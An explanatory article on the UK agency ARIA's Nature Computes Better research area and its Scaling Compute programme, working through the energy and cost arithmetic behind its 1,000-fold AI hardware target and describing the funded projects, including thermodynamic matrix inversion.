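# ARIA's Nature Computes Better: the UK search for alternative AI hardware

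## ARIA and the 2023 case for learning from nature's computers

Nature Computes Better is a research area of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds high-risk science. Its premise is that computers that borrow principles from physics and biology could run artificial intelligence (AI) for far less money and energy than today's chips. Suraj Bramhavar, an electrical engineer, opened the area in October 2023. In August 2026 ARIA merged it into a broader area, Nature-Inspired Computation, without changing its remit or active grants.

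### How ARIA places its bets

ARIA was established in January 2023 under the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, which allows for research that "carries a high risk of failure". It is modelled on DARPA, the US military's research agency, but has a much smaller budget of about £1 billion over five years, compared with DARPA's $4 billion a year. In ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, said, "Many attempts will not succeed".

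Programme directors hold most of the discretion and typically serve three years, with a possible extension of two, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). A director picks a field, publishes a thesis for criticism, asks the chief executive for a budget and then chooses the projects. Committees only advise, and Ilan Gur, Fisher's predecessor, told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that even the oversight committee for ARIA's climate-cooling programme could raise concerns publicly at any time but could not stop a project. The director reviews each team every quarter and can begin closing a project. As an example of the system working, Gur cited Bramhavar, who decided within six months that two of his projects were not what he had thought, after which ARIA moved to shut both.

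One of the MPs, Allison Gardner, objected that difficult equipment can take three years just to start working, and by then the money has run out. Gur replied that a programme of three to five years is a first step, which ARIA can follow with another. Matt Clifford, the agency's chair, added that if nobody else wants to pay by that point, the programme has failed. Gardner's objection has some force in Bramhavar's field, because a new kind of chip takes years to design and manufacture before anyone can test it in a working machine.

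ARIA calls a field like this one an opportunity space. ARIA (2023) explained in *Diving deeper into ARIA opportunity spaces* that such a space must be important if true, under-explored relative to its potential, and ripe for new people or resources. Within a space, a programme is a coordinated set of projects with a shared target. Bramhavar's programme is Scaling Compute. An opportunity seed is a grant of up to £500,000 for an exploratory project outside any programme, and ARIA's *Nature Computes Better* page lists ten of them, on subjects including single-celled organisms and optical computing. Fisher describes opportunity spaces as "hypotheses about the future" in ARIA's *Opportunity spaces*, and the founding document of Nature Computes Better is best read as a hypothesis that somebody thought worth paying to test.

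Bramhavar came to ARIA from Sync Computing, where he was co-founder and chief technology officer. The company helps customers make better use of cloud computing and grew out of his research at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, according to his ARIA biography. He had also worked at Intel on silicon photonics, which uses light to carry data to and from chips.

His starting idea was narrower than the field he later defined. The interviewer in ARIA's *Scaling compute in the age of AI + taking inspiration from nature* (2023) introduced it as a thesis about using stochasticity, or randomness, to improve AI hardware. Digital designers work hard to keep noise out of their circuits, and AI programmers then add it back. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion, for example, start from noise, so software has to generate the random numbers.

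On IEEE Spectrum's podcast *Fixing the Future* in 2024, Bramhavar described two ways to do better. Engineers could tolerate noise. Neural networks need less numerical precision than researchers assumed, so an imprecise analogue circuit (one that computes with continuous quantities such as currents) might be good enough. Engineers could also exploit noise by letting a physically noisy device supply the randomness. But he said the interface between the noisy device and the rest of the computer can cancel out the whole saving.

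### The argument of October 2023

*Nature computes better* (Bramhavar, 2023) presents its case in a few pages of beliefs and observations. The first version had three beliefs, one of which went straight from the efficiency of living systems to hardware built on statistical physics. The current version has four beliefs and separates these two ideas. This improves the argument because physics-based hardware could succeed even if biologists never work out how cells compute.

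For some sixty years, the chip industry delivered more computing power at falling cost, a trend known as Moore's law. Bramhavar claims that this has ended and that better performance now requires exponentially rising spending, just as AI increases demand. He charted the rising costs of chip factories, of the lithography machines that print circuits, and of training an AI model, along with the small number of firms still able to work at the leading edge. He told IEEE Spectrum that an AI researcher outside those firms has to join a large technology company or raise £100 million.

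He called the demand "unsustainable" but gave no threshold at which it becomes so. Conventional chips are also still improving. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines CMOS, the standard manufacturing technology for silicon chips, and reports that the number of arithmetic operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000. For graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, it doubled about every 2.7 years over the past 15 years. At that pace, a thousandfold improvement takes 27 years. That is slow enough to make alternatives worth investigating, but any alternative has to beat conventional chips as they continue to improve.

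Some people at ARIA also worry about the risks of giving AI more computing power. One is David Dalrymple, a fellow director of Bramhavar's, who wanted to certify AI systems as safe by mathematical proof. When the agency's interviewer asked whether their plans conflicted, Bramhavar answered that if both programmes succeeded, AI would be safe and transformative, but he did not address what would happen if the cheap hardware arrived before the safety proofs.

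If economics is limiting progress in silicon, computing needs an alternative, and Bramhavar proposes looking to nature, which he considers orders of magnitude more efficient at a wide range of tasks. The approach he found most neglected draws on statistical physics, the study of systems with many randomly moving parts, and nonlinear dynamics, the study of systems whose response is not proportional to the input. A ball that rolls into a valley finds the lowest point without calculating anything. Similarly, engineers can in principle build a circuit whose lowest-energy state encodes the answer to a problem, let it settle, and read off the answer. He observed that quantum computing and neuromorphic computing (which imitates neurons) already have active research communities, while this kind of energy minimisation has had far less attention.

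A field can be empty for good reasons. A month later, Bramhavar (2023) acknowledged in his programme thesis, *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost*, that for one such use, inverting matrices, nobody had yet shown working hardware or compared it with digital alternatives.

His last belief makes the project look tractable. Modern AI does many things with a few mathematical operations, above all matrix multiplication, in which a chip multiplies long lists of numbers and adds up the products. Even a device that could only multiply matrices would have a huge market if it did so cheaply.

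Both training and inference use the operation. In training, a computer adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of them, until its outputs match the data. Bramhavar compares the parameters to a long chain of knobs. The standard method, backpropagation, works backward from the end of the chain to find which way to turn each knob, and every small turn takes an enormous calculation across many GPUs. In inference, the computer runs the finished model with its parameters fixed. Inference is easier for unusual hardware because the device need not rewrite its settings millions of times. Most research on AI hardware focuses on inference, although training determines what a model can do.

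Bramhavar points out that researchers favour algorithms that run well on the chips they have, and chip designers in turn build for the algorithms already in use. As a result, established chipmakers have put the most effort into perfecting matrix multiplication. A device that does something else well has little use until there are algorithms that need it.

Bramhavar also said that algorithmic advances, though plentiful, rarely change the industry's fundamental dynamics. He offered no figures for this, but the case for new hardware does not depend on it. Savings from better algorithms and better hardware multiply, so new hardware can be worth having however fast algorithms improve.

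### What it costs to flip a bit and to move it

Physics limits how little energy conventional computing can use. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Bramhavar wrote that the energy needed to flip a digital bit has levelled off at about 1,000 times this limit, and that sending the bit across a chip takes 10,000 times more energy than flipping it. The table shows his ratios converted to joules, beside the energy figures that Ho and colleagues collected. An attojoule (aJ) is 10⁻¹⁸ joules, a femtojoule (fJ) is 10⁻¹⁵ joules, and a picojoule (pJ) is 10⁻¹² joules.

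| Event | Implied by Bramhavar's ratios | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | 2.9 aJ per bit | 100 aJ to 100 fJ per logic gate |
| Sending a bit across a chip | 29 fJ | 600 fJ |
| Reading a bit from main memory | no figure | about 5 pJ |
| Sending a bit off the chip | no figure | 1 to 10 pJ |

By Bramhavar's numbers, flipping a bit once and sending it across the chip together use about 29 femtojoules. The flip accounts for one part in 10,000 of that energy, so a perfect switch, working right at Landauer's limit, would reduce the total by 0.01 per cent.

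Wires use so much energy because each one stores charge. Driving a signal down a wire takes ½*CV*² of energy, where *V* is the voltage and *C* is the capacitance, which grows with the wire's length. Ho and colleagues put the capacitance at about 2 picofarads per centimetre, which has barely changed in one or two decades even as transistors shrank. At 0.65 volts, sending a signal down a centimetre of wire takes about 420 femtojoules. Bramhavar's 29 femtojoules would drive a signal 0.7 millimetres, so he probably understated the energy needed to cross a whole chip.

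The figures from Ho and colleagues, however, put his ratio between moving and switching anywhere from 6 to 6,000, partly because a logic gate contains several transistors. Real chips also don't send every bit across their full width after every flip, so the share of a whole chip's power that goes into its wires is a better guide. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 analysis that put this share at roughly half of the power spent on switching and signalling, and they think wires have probably come to dominate since. If half the power goes into wires, switching that used no power would at best halve the total. That saving is much larger than a hundredth of one per cent but far smaller than a thousandfold reduction.

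Any large gain therefore has to come from moving data less. Bramhavar reached the same conclusion in his November thesis, where he argued that a candidate technology must either tackle arithmetic and data transfer together or do so much computation per transfer that moving data adds little to each operation. In-memory computing, which does the arithmetic where the data are stored, is the obvious example of the first approach.

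Reliable hardware also can't close the whole thousandfold gap between the energy of a bit flip and Landauer's limit, because a switch that works at the limit makes errors constantly. Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage needs 10 to 100 times more energy, which would leave a gap of 10 to 100 on Bramhavar's figure. His early interest in noise is relevant here because a machine that tolerates some errors could give up part of that safety margin.

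Ho and colleagues estimate that ordinary digital chips could reach at most about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 processors, accounting for switching, wires and leakage. Their uncertainty is wide, and they left out reversible logic, which uses circuits that avoid discarding the energy of each bit. Supporters of either alternative hardware or conventional chips can find encouragement in the estimate, since it falls short of a thousandfold gain but leaves room for about twenty years of conventional improvement at the recent pace.

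### Comparing a chatbot with a brain

In the October document, Bramhavar claimed, without showing the calculation, that a single user's ChatGPT session takes about 150 times more power than a whole human brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so the claim implies 3 kilowatts per user, about what a British kettle draws.

The accuracy of that claim depends on how many people share the machine, because a data centre serves many users on the same processors at once. If a server drew 3 kilowatts while handling 100 conversations, each user would account for 30 watts, or one and a half times the power a human brain uses.

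Power is also the wrong quantity for comparing finished work, because it leaves out time. Suppose a person takes half an hour to write a page. At 20 watts, the brain uses 36 kilojoules. A chatbot that drew the full 3 kilowatts and wrote the page in ten seconds would use 30 kilojoules, so on Bramhavar's own figure the machine uses slightly less energy for this task. Including a share of the energy used to train the model would raise the machine's total, but a fair comparison would then also have to include the energy that went into the writer's years of schooling.

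It is also hard to say how much computation the brain does with its 20 watts. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) explain that the brain uses energy to pump ions across cell membranes, remodel its connections and clear debris, as well as to signal. They call brains by far the most energy-efficient computing devices known, but concede that it may not be possible to state their efficiency exactly until there is a biological equivalent of the arithmetic operation to count.

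One estimate they cite is that mimicking a human brain on computers would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. The estimate is based on a project to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail, so it measures the energy needed to imitate living tissue on machines unsuited to the job, not the energy needed to do what brains do. Whether brains or computers use less energy also depends on the task. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies ten-digit numbers with a tiny fraction of the energy a person would need.

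Still, a human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms, runs on 20 watts, and can hold a conversation, learn from a few examples and steer a body through a crowd, so no law of physics forbids doing all this with so little mass and power. Bramhavar fairly calls nature an "existence proof" in this sense.

An existence proof does not show how to build the thing it proves possible. Bramhavar identified three differences between natural systems and computers: natural systems mix memory with processing, are noisy and not purely binary, and have no central clock. Chiel and colleagues stress other features, such as sparse connections, low firing rates and wiring in three dimensions. Any of these might explain the brain's efficiency, or might be a side effect of being made of cells. When IEEE Spectrum asked Bramhavar in 2024 whether neuromorphic computing could deliver savings of the size he wanted, he said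 he did not know.

Chips also have to be manufactured, whereas brains grow. Designers of digital chips have software that predicts very accurately how a circuit will behave before anyone pays to make it, but designers of more unusual hardware mostly lack such tools. The October document acknowledges that difficulties with scalability, manufacturability and achieving a real economic advantage have held back new computing technologies before. Bramhavar proposed treating those constraints as a spur to invention, and when he turned the argument into a programme, he set a target of AI hardware at a thousandth of the cost.

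## How the case became a 1,000-fold cost target, 2023–2024

Bramhavar published his programme thesis in November 2023 and invited criticism before ARIA committed any money. He started from the three features that set natural systems apart from digital computers: merged memory and processing, tolerance of noise, and the lack of a clock. He argued that designers of neuromorphic chips had mostly copied only the first, and that hardware combining all three could achieve much more.

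He also wanted a task narrow enough to focus researchers and valuable enough to attract investment, as code-breaking had been for quantum computing. He chose AI and selected three of its computational primitives, the basic operations on which larger computations are built: matrix multiplication, matrix inversion and Monte Carlo sampling.

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying by it turns a list of inputs into a list of outputs, each a weighted sum of the inputs. Inverting the matrix makes it possible to recover the inputs from the outputs. This takes a lot of computation on a digital computer, where doubling the width of the matrix takes roughly eight times as much work with the usual methods. Monte Carlo sampling explores a problem by drawing many random examples. Weather forecasters and materials scientists use it, often to search for low-energy solutions, and the randomness helps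 the search move past a solution that is only better than those nearby and find one with lower energy.

### Arithmetic with resistors

A single resistor can multiply two numbers. By Ohm's law, the current through it equals the voltage across it times its conductance, a measure of how easily current flows. With 0.2 volts across a conductance of 10 microsiemens, the current is 2 microamps. A second resistor with 0.1 volts across 20 microsiemens also carries 2 microamps. If both currents flow into one wire, that wire carries 4 microamps, because by Kirchhoff's law the current leaving a junction equals the current entering it. Two resistors and a junction therefore compute 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 20. In Bramhavar's illustration, a digital circuit needs seven logic gates just to add two two-bit numbers.

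Engineers can multiply by a whole matrix using a grid of wires with a resistor at every crossing. The conductances *G* represent the matrix, and the voltages *V* represent the inputs. The current on output wire *i* is then the sum of *G*ᵢⱼ*V*ⱼ over all inputs *j*. A grid with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs does a million multiplications at once, and the numbers in the matrix don't have to move to a processor. Bramhavar's argument about data movement is an argument for this kind of in-memory computing.

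The two resistors in the example give off 0.6 microwatts of heat. If the currents take ten nanoseconds to settle, the calculation uses 6 femtojoules. Bramhavar put AI chips then on sale at 1 to 10 trillion operations per joule, so they would use 300 to 3,000 femtojoules for two multiplications and an addition. The resistors appear to use 50 to 500 times less energy, but the figure for the digital chips includes the energy for much more than arithmetic.

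### Precision, conversion and data movement

A resistor's conductance is never exactly right. If the first one conducts 5 per cent too well, the total is 4.1 microamps instead of 4. An 8-bit reading divides the range from zero to 4 microamps into 256 steps of about 0.016 microamps, so the error is about six steps. Heat also makes the current fluctuate, and conductances can drift over time.

The rest of the machine is digital, so the circuit also has to convert numbers into voltages, then convert the resulting currents back into numbers. If the converter that reads the output used one picojoule (1,000 femtojoules) per reading, it would use more than 150 times as much energy as the arithmetic in the two-resistor example. A bigger grid spreads that energy over more multiplications. With 1,000 inputs, one reading covers 1,000 multiplications, which works out to one femtojoule each. But a sum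 of 1,000 products can take many more values than a single product, so the converter must either distinguish finer levels or discard detail, and each extra bit of resolution typically at least doubles the energy it needs. Bramhavar's thesis proposes "mixed-signal" circuits, which combine analogue and digital parts, but does not estimate how much energy the converters would use.

Data also has to be moved again if the model does not fit in the grid. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that ARIA later used as a benchmark, has 175 billion parameters, which take up 175 gigabytes at one byte each. By Bramhavar's figures, products on sale stored about 10 gigabytes per square centimetre, so the parameters would need 17.5 square centimetres. A more efficient research chip that he cited did 40 trillion operations per joule but stored only a hundredth as much in the same area. On that chip, GPT-3 would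 cover 1,750 square centimetres, nearly three sheets of A4. A designer could spread the model over many chips, which then have to exchange results, or keep reloading parameters from outside, which loses the main advantage of computing in memory.

Bramhavar responds to the precision problem by arguing that AI tolerates low precision. Other researchers had proposed analogue and optical multipliers with limited precision but projected gains of more than a thousandfold. As evidence that such precision might be enough, he cites the research chip in the previous comparison, which ran neural networks with four-bit numbers.

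That is decent evidence for inference, which the chip was built for. It also weakens the case for analogue hardware, because the chip was digital. If neural networks can run on four-bit numbers, conventional designers can use that precision too, and an analogue multiplier has to beat a digital one that has already benefited from the lower precision.

### The move from inference to training

The November thesis left open which AI workload to pursue. After workshops and public feedback, Bramhavar settled on training, which most hardware researchers had passed over for technical and economic reasons. AI researchers' progress increasingly depended on how much computing power they could get to train new models. Training hardware therefore met ARIA's requirement that a field be important and under-explored.

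Training is also a much harder test for imprecise hardware because it makes many tiny adjustments, which rounding can erase. Suppose a parameter lies between −1 and 1 and the hardware stores it in 256 steps. Each step is about 0.008, so an adjustment of 0.0001 is lost, and so are the next hundred if the hardware rounds after each one. When the chipmaker NVIDIA trained the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2023, it did much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers but dealt with this problem by keeping a 32-bit copy of the parameters and applying the updates to that copy.

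Kanter (2023), in *MLPerf*, described 8-bit arithmetic as "on the frontier of feasibility" for training large language models. David Kanter directs MLCommons, the industry group behind MLPerf, a benchmark suite that measures how fast hardware trains or runs specified AI models. His assessment came two months before Bramhavar's thesis and suggests that the low precision already working in inference chips was some way from working in training.

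Training would also mean resetting the resistors in a grid repeatedly. One possible solution is a different training method, and Bramhavar pointed to energy-based algorithms, including equilibrium propagation. In equilibrium propagation, a network settles into a low-energy state, a small push moves its output towards the right answer, and the network settles again. The difference between the two states shows how to adjust each connection, using only information available at that connection. That suits a physical device well, but Bramhavar acknowledged that nobody had shown such algorithms working at scale or on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

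The consultation also led Bramhavar to conclude that economics matters as much as technical capability in deciding whether industry adopts a technology, so he put more weight on measuring the cost of existing machines. He found that funders were neglecting system-level analysis, the study of how a better component affects the whole computer.

### The March 2024 call

ARIA opened applications for a £42 million programme on 12 March 2024. PublicTechnology's *Government R&D unit unveils £42m project to 'redefine' computing* called it the agency's first full programme and described its aim as cutting the cost of AI by 99.9 per cent. ARIA's call for proposals, *Scaling compute* (2024), gave the more specific aim of showing that the hardware costs of training large AI models could fall more than 1,000-fold "without primarily relying on leading-edge fabrication facilities".

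The second condition follows from Bramhavar's diagnosis of the chip industry. A cheaper chip that depended on the same few leading-edge factories would leave AI developers competing for the same scarce supply. ARIA linked that scarcity to geopolitics as well as cost. The word "primarily" still allows some advanced parts.

| Technical area | Budget | Expected awards | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold solutions | up to £26m | 2 to 4 | Working prototypes for matrix inversion, matrix multiplication or connectivity |
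| Bold ideas | up to £8m | 3 to 5 | Laboratory prototypes of more radical approaches |
| System simulation | up to £5m | 1 | Open-source software to predict the performance and cost of complete systems |
| Test and evaluation | £3m (indicative) | separate competition | Independent checks on targets and cost estimates |

Teams working on bold solutions had to use devices that existing CMOS factories could make. ARIA's *Clarification questions for TA1-3* told applicants that this did not restrict them to digital circuits, and that a resistor grid would qualify if such a factory could produce it. Teams working on bold ideas could use any manufacturing method. ARIA did not expect to fund algorithms that would provide most of their benefit on ordinary commercial chips.

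Monte Carlo sampling was no longer one of the named building blocks, though a team could still propose it as a bold idea. The third was now connectivity. Any chip eventually reaches a size limit, after which performance depends on the interconnect, the links that carry data between chips. For example, Kanter reported that the reference version of the GPT-3 training benchmark needs at least 64 processors.

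ARIA let applicants choose the precision for matrix multiplication, as long as the trained model reached MLPerf's quality standard. It also required that efficiency be measured across the whole system, so teams had to count the converters as well as the resistors.

The matrix-inversion target was the most precise. A device had to find the inverse of random positive semi-definite matrices to within 1 per cent, in a tenth of the time and with a thousandth of the energy of the best known alternative. Together, those two ratios mean a hundredth of the average power. Positive semi-definite matrices suit physical devices because most of them describe a bowl-shaped energy surface with a single lowest point, into which a system can settle. (If the bowl is flat in some direction, the matrix has no inverse, so the test can only use those without flat directions.)

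Standard training does not depend on inverting large matrices, so a device that met this target would not by itself make training cheaper. ARIA reasoned that less expensive inversion might revive other training methods. Gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts a model using the local slope of its error. Some alternatives also use the curvature of the error to choose better steps, which involves inverting a matrix. These methods had not shown a significant advantage over gradient descent, partly because inversion takes so much computation. A thousandfold saving by this route therefore requires both a new device and an algorithm that outperforms gradient descent when it can use that device.

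Over at most four years, the teams had to demonstrate working components and then use system-level analysis to argue that a full-scale machine could train a large model at a thousandth of the cost. They did not have to build that machine. Their argument therefore depended heavily on simulation software, and the existing packages for unusual hardware mostly dealt with inference rather than training.

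### What £4.4 million pays for

ARIA set its overall targets by plotting time against cost for three MLPerf training workloads. Its worked example used a GPT-3 result in which 512 NVIDIA H100 GPUs finished in 58.3 minutes. ARIA added operating and capital costs and arrived at £4.4 million.

The run used 512 GPUs for 58.3 minutes, or about 497 GPU-hours. At £4.4 million, that is more than £8,800 per GPU-hour, far too much for electricity or for an hour's share of the price of a chip that lasts several years. Dividing the total by the number of GPUs instead gives about £8,600 each, which looks like a purchase price. The £4.4 million therefore seems to be roughly the cost of a machine that can complete the benchmark in an hour, with the full price of the hardware charged to a single run.

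Spreading the price of the hardware over its life gives a much lower cost. According to Data Center Dynamics' *UK's ARIA seeks ideas to cut AI compute costs by 1000*, an H100 sold for up to $40,000, or about £31,000. Over four years of continuous use, that is 89 pence an hour. At that rate, the GPUs for the run cost about £440. Electricity adds £70, at 700 watts per GPU and 20 pence per kilowatt-hour. The total of about £510 leaves out servers, networking and cooling, but even several times that amount would be less than £4,400, a thousandth of ARIA's figure. By this accounting, existing hardware had already met the target when ARIA set it.

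So the target is demanding only if it refers to the price of the machine. The full-charge method also explains why ARIA plotted cost against time. In the same round of tests, NVIDIA completed the GPT-3 benchmark in 3.92 minutes with 10,752 H100s. That took 21 times as many GPUs as the slower run but only about 40 per cent more GPU-hours, so the extra speed would add far more to the price for a buyer than for a customer renting by the hour.

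*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) instead spread the hardware cost over time. It estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a thousandfold saving would offset about eight years of growth. Spreading the cost works for estimating what a developer spends on one model. ARIA's method does not give the cost of training a model in the usual sense, but it helps show who can afford the equipment, one of Bramhavar's original concerns.

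The benchmark starts with a partly trained GPT-3 and covers, by Kanter's figures, about 0.4 per cent of the full training. At the same speed, the 512 GPUs would need about ten days for the full training. On the full-charge method, the ten-day job costs about the same as the one-hour test because both need the same machine.

A thousandfold cut would mean a machine that does the work of 512 H100s, finishes the benchmark in under an hour and costs about £4,400, or £8.60 for each GPU it replaces. It would also have to use less power. If it drew as much as the 512 GPUs, it would use £2.5 million of electricity over four years at 20 pence per kilowatt-hour.

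ARIA acknowledged that its £4.4 million figure left out network switches, optical cables and cooling. Those costs limit how much better chips can save. If they made up a fifth of a system's price and stayed the same, even free chips would cut the total only fivefold. The target also excludes staff costs, which Cottier and colleagues found were among the largest expenses in developing leading models, alongside chips.

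The implied £8,600 per H100 is little more than a quarter of the top retail price, and may reflect a discount or an estimate of what the chip costs to make. ARIA asked its teams to estimate manufacturing costs for their own devices, so comparing those estimates with the retail price of an H100 would count NVIDIA's profit margin as part of the saving.

In June 2024, ARIA advertised for evaluators in a second call titled *Scaling compute* (2024), offering up to £1 million, a third of the indicative budget. It now wanted cost models that included interconnect, cooling and energy, and it described the programme's targets as "moving targets". They had already moved before the programme began, because NVIDIA's software improvements had made the 512-GPU run about 10 per cent faster than in the previous round of tests, on the same type of chip.

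## The funded projects and what they have shown since 2024

By the time ARIA announced its teams in October 2024, the programme had grown from £42 million to nearly £50 million. ARIA's *A deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024) introduces 12 projects, two of them from the chip startup Rain AI.

| Group | Team and leader | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Imec (James Myers) | Predict the cost and efficiency of machines that mix different types of logic, memory and interconnect |
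| Simulation | Imperial, Edinburgh and Cambridge (Aaron Zhao, Luo Mai, Robert Mullins) | Predict how large AI models will run on future hardware |
| Networking | Alphawave Semi (Tony Chan Carusone) | Link tens of thousands of AI chips up to 150 metres apart |
| Networking | Oxford (Noa Zilberman) | Design a new interconnect for large AI systems |
| Primitives | Fractile (Walter Goodwin) | Multiply matrices with analogue circuits inside memory |
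| Primitives | King's College London (Bipin Rajendran) | Multiply matrices with neuromorphic circuits |
| Primitives | Normal Computing (Patrick Coles) | Invert matrices using random fluctuations |
| Primitives | Signaloid (Phillip Stanley-Marbell) | Invert matrices approximately with digital hardware |
| Primitives | Rain AI (Jack Kendall) | Apply matrix inverses with analogue transistor arrays |
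| Primitives | Rain AI (Benjamin Scellier) | Simulate equilibrium propagation in large networks |
| Primitives | Cornell (Peter McMahon) | Train models on low-precision hardware |
| Primitives | KU Leuven (Marian Verhelst, Wim Dehaene) | Solve combinatorial problems with mixed-signal processors |

ARIA had planned to fund one simulator. A second is useful because the programme relies heavily on simulation, and researchers can check two independent models against each other. Imec, a Belgian research centre, also knows what leading-edge chips cost to make.

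Alphawave wants to send more than 10 terabits per second through each millimetre of a chip's edge. At 10 terabits per second, one millimetre of edge could carry all of GPT-3's parameters, at one byte each, in 0.14 seconds.

Three of the eight primitives projects concern matrix inversion, which standard training does not need. Only Fractile and King's set out to improve matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in today's AI. Much of ARIA's primitives portfolio is therefore hardware that also needs a new training algorithm to be useful.

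KU Leuven's project is even further from ordinary AI training. It tackles problems such as finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities, which has about 60 million billion possible routes for 20 cities. The team is designing an Ising machine, a circuit of latches that each settle into one of two states, like magnets pointing up or down. The connections between latches give some combinations of states more energy than others, and the designer sets these connections so that the lowest-energy combination represents the best answer.

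### Why ARIA stayed with existing factories

ARIA favoured new uses of existing CMOS technology because they had a clear route to manufacture at scale. It turned down many proposals on optical computing, memory materials and algorithms, although it called them excellent. This preference makes sense for a programme lasting at most four years, since a team with a new material first has to get a factory to work with it.

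This choice requires more chip area. Researchers who work on memory materials hope to store each parameter in one tiny device at a crossing of a grid. SRAM, the fast memory in ordinary logic chips, normally takes six transistors to store one bit. Storing GPT-3 in SRAM at one byte per parameter would take 8.4 trillion transistors, about as many as in 105 NVIDIA H100s.

Bramhavar used the smaller opportunity seeds to cover some of what the main programme left out. Martin Booth at Oxford has one for manufacturing optical computers at scale. Deep Science Ventures, which creates science startups, is working on a probabilistic processor that uses magnetic tunnel junctions. Each junction has two magnetic layers separated by a thin insulator, and its resistance depends on whether the layers point the same way. If the energy barrier is low enough, heat alone flips the magnetic direction of one layer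 back and forth, so the device produces random bits without software. This is close to Bramhavar's original idea about noise. Kirsty Wan at Exeter is studying cognition in single-celled organisms, which have no neurons.

The ten seeds can cost at most £5 million in total. Tech.eu's *Fractile receives £5M from ARIA Scaling Compute programme* reported that Fractile alone received the same amount.

### Inverting a matrix by measuring its noise

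Normal Computing, a New York startup that former Google researchers founded in 2022, wants to invert matrices with about a thousandth of the energy a GPU uses. Its method relies on coupled oscillators, which behave like weights joined by springs. If *x* lists how far each weight is from its resting position, the system's energy is ½*x*ᵀ*Ax*, where the matrix *A* holds the spring strengths.

Heat makes the weights fluctuate around their resting positions, and the stiffer the springs, the smaller the fluctuations. *Digitally Optimized Initializations for Fast Thermodynamic Computing* (Moroder, Binder and Goold, 2026) states that at equilibrium the covariance of the positions is *kT*·*A*⁻¹. Covariance here is the average product of two weights' displacements from rest, or the variance when a weight is paired with itself. Measuring the covariance and dividing it by *kT* therefore gives the inverse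 of the matrix *A*.

For two weights and the matrix *A* = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the energy is *x*₁² + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂². Moving both weights one unit in the same direction takes 3 units of energy, but moving them one unit in opposite directions takes only 1. The weights therefore spend more time on opposite sides of their rest positions, which makes their covariance negative. In units where *kT* is 1, each weight has a variance of 2/3, and their covariance is −1/3. These values form the matrix [[2/3, −1/3], [−1/3, 2/3]], which is the inverse of *A* because multiplying the two gives the identity matrix, [[1, 0], [0, 1]].

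Measuring those numbers accurately takes many samples. For this kind of fluctuation, *N* independent samples give the variance with a relative error of about √(2/*N*). An accuracy of 1 per cent, the level in ARIA's matrix-inversion target, needs 20,000 samples, and 0.1 per cent needs 2 million.

Samples taken too close together are not independent, and the necessary wait between them depends on the matrix. In the example, the weights settle three times more slowly when they move in opposite directions than when they move together, because the force pulling them back is three times weaker. Moroder and colleagues propose that an ordinary processor first find the slowest motions, then start the device with those motions already at their equilibrium spread. For the two weights, that would make settling up to three times faster. They tested the idea numerically, not on hardware, and it requires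 a digital chip to do part of the computation.

The averaging also takes arithmetic. An 8-by-8 matrix of this kind has 36 distinct entries, so estimating all of them from 20,000 samples takes 720,000 multiplications. A digital computer can invert the same matrix directly with about 500. The gap narrows as matrices get larger, but with 20,000 samples, averaging takes more arithmetic than direct inversion until the matrix is roughly 20,000 wide. A competitive inverter would need analogue circuits to do the averaging as well.

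### The eight-oscillator prototype

Normal's researchers have shown that the principle works on a small scale. *A First Demonstration of Thermodynamic Matrix Inversion*, by Melanson, Hunter Gordon and colleagues, describes a circuit board with eight oscillators and 28 couplings, one for each pair. To invert a matrix, the researchers set the board's capacitances to represent it, let the circuit reach equilibrium and measured its fluctuations. They inverted a 4-by-4 matrix, then an 8-by-8 one on three copies of the board.

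The error fell as the researchers took more samples, then levelled off, which they attributed to imperfections in the experiment. More samples can't correct an imperfection such as a capacitor that is a few per cent off, because the board then gives an accurate inverse of slightly the wrong matrix.

The natural noise in the circuit was also too weak to use. According to Quanta Magazine's *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow*, the team had to use energy to add noise from a random-number generator, although Coles told the magazine that the computation runs "for free" once noise drives it. At room temperature, heat makes the voltage on a one-nanofarad capacitor fluctuate by only about 2 microvolts. On a one-femtofarad capacitor, a million times smaller, the voltage fluctuates by about 2 millivolts, so a miniaturised circuit has a better chance of running on real thermal noise.

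The case for building a larger device rests on how the method scales. Melanson and colleagues expect the time for thermodynamic inversion to grow with the square of the matrix's width, compared with roughly the cube for standard digital methods. If so, a large enough device would be faster than those methods, however slow each step is.

*Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues, 2026) examines the physical limits of such a device. Coles and one other co-author work at Normal. The paper divides a computation into a driving period, in which the system changes to represent the problem, and a sampling period. The energy wasted in driving, multiplied by the driving time, cannot fall below a limit that depends on the temperature, the friction and how much the fluctuations have to change.

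Suppose a computation takes 10 microseconds, 2 for driving and 8 for sampling. Increasing the sampling time to 9 microseconds improves the accuracy, but if the total stays the same, it halves the driving time and doubles the minimum waste. Reaching that minimum also requires knowing the final distribution, which is the answer to the problem. Rolandi and colleagues therefore devised methods that come close to the minimum without that knowledge.

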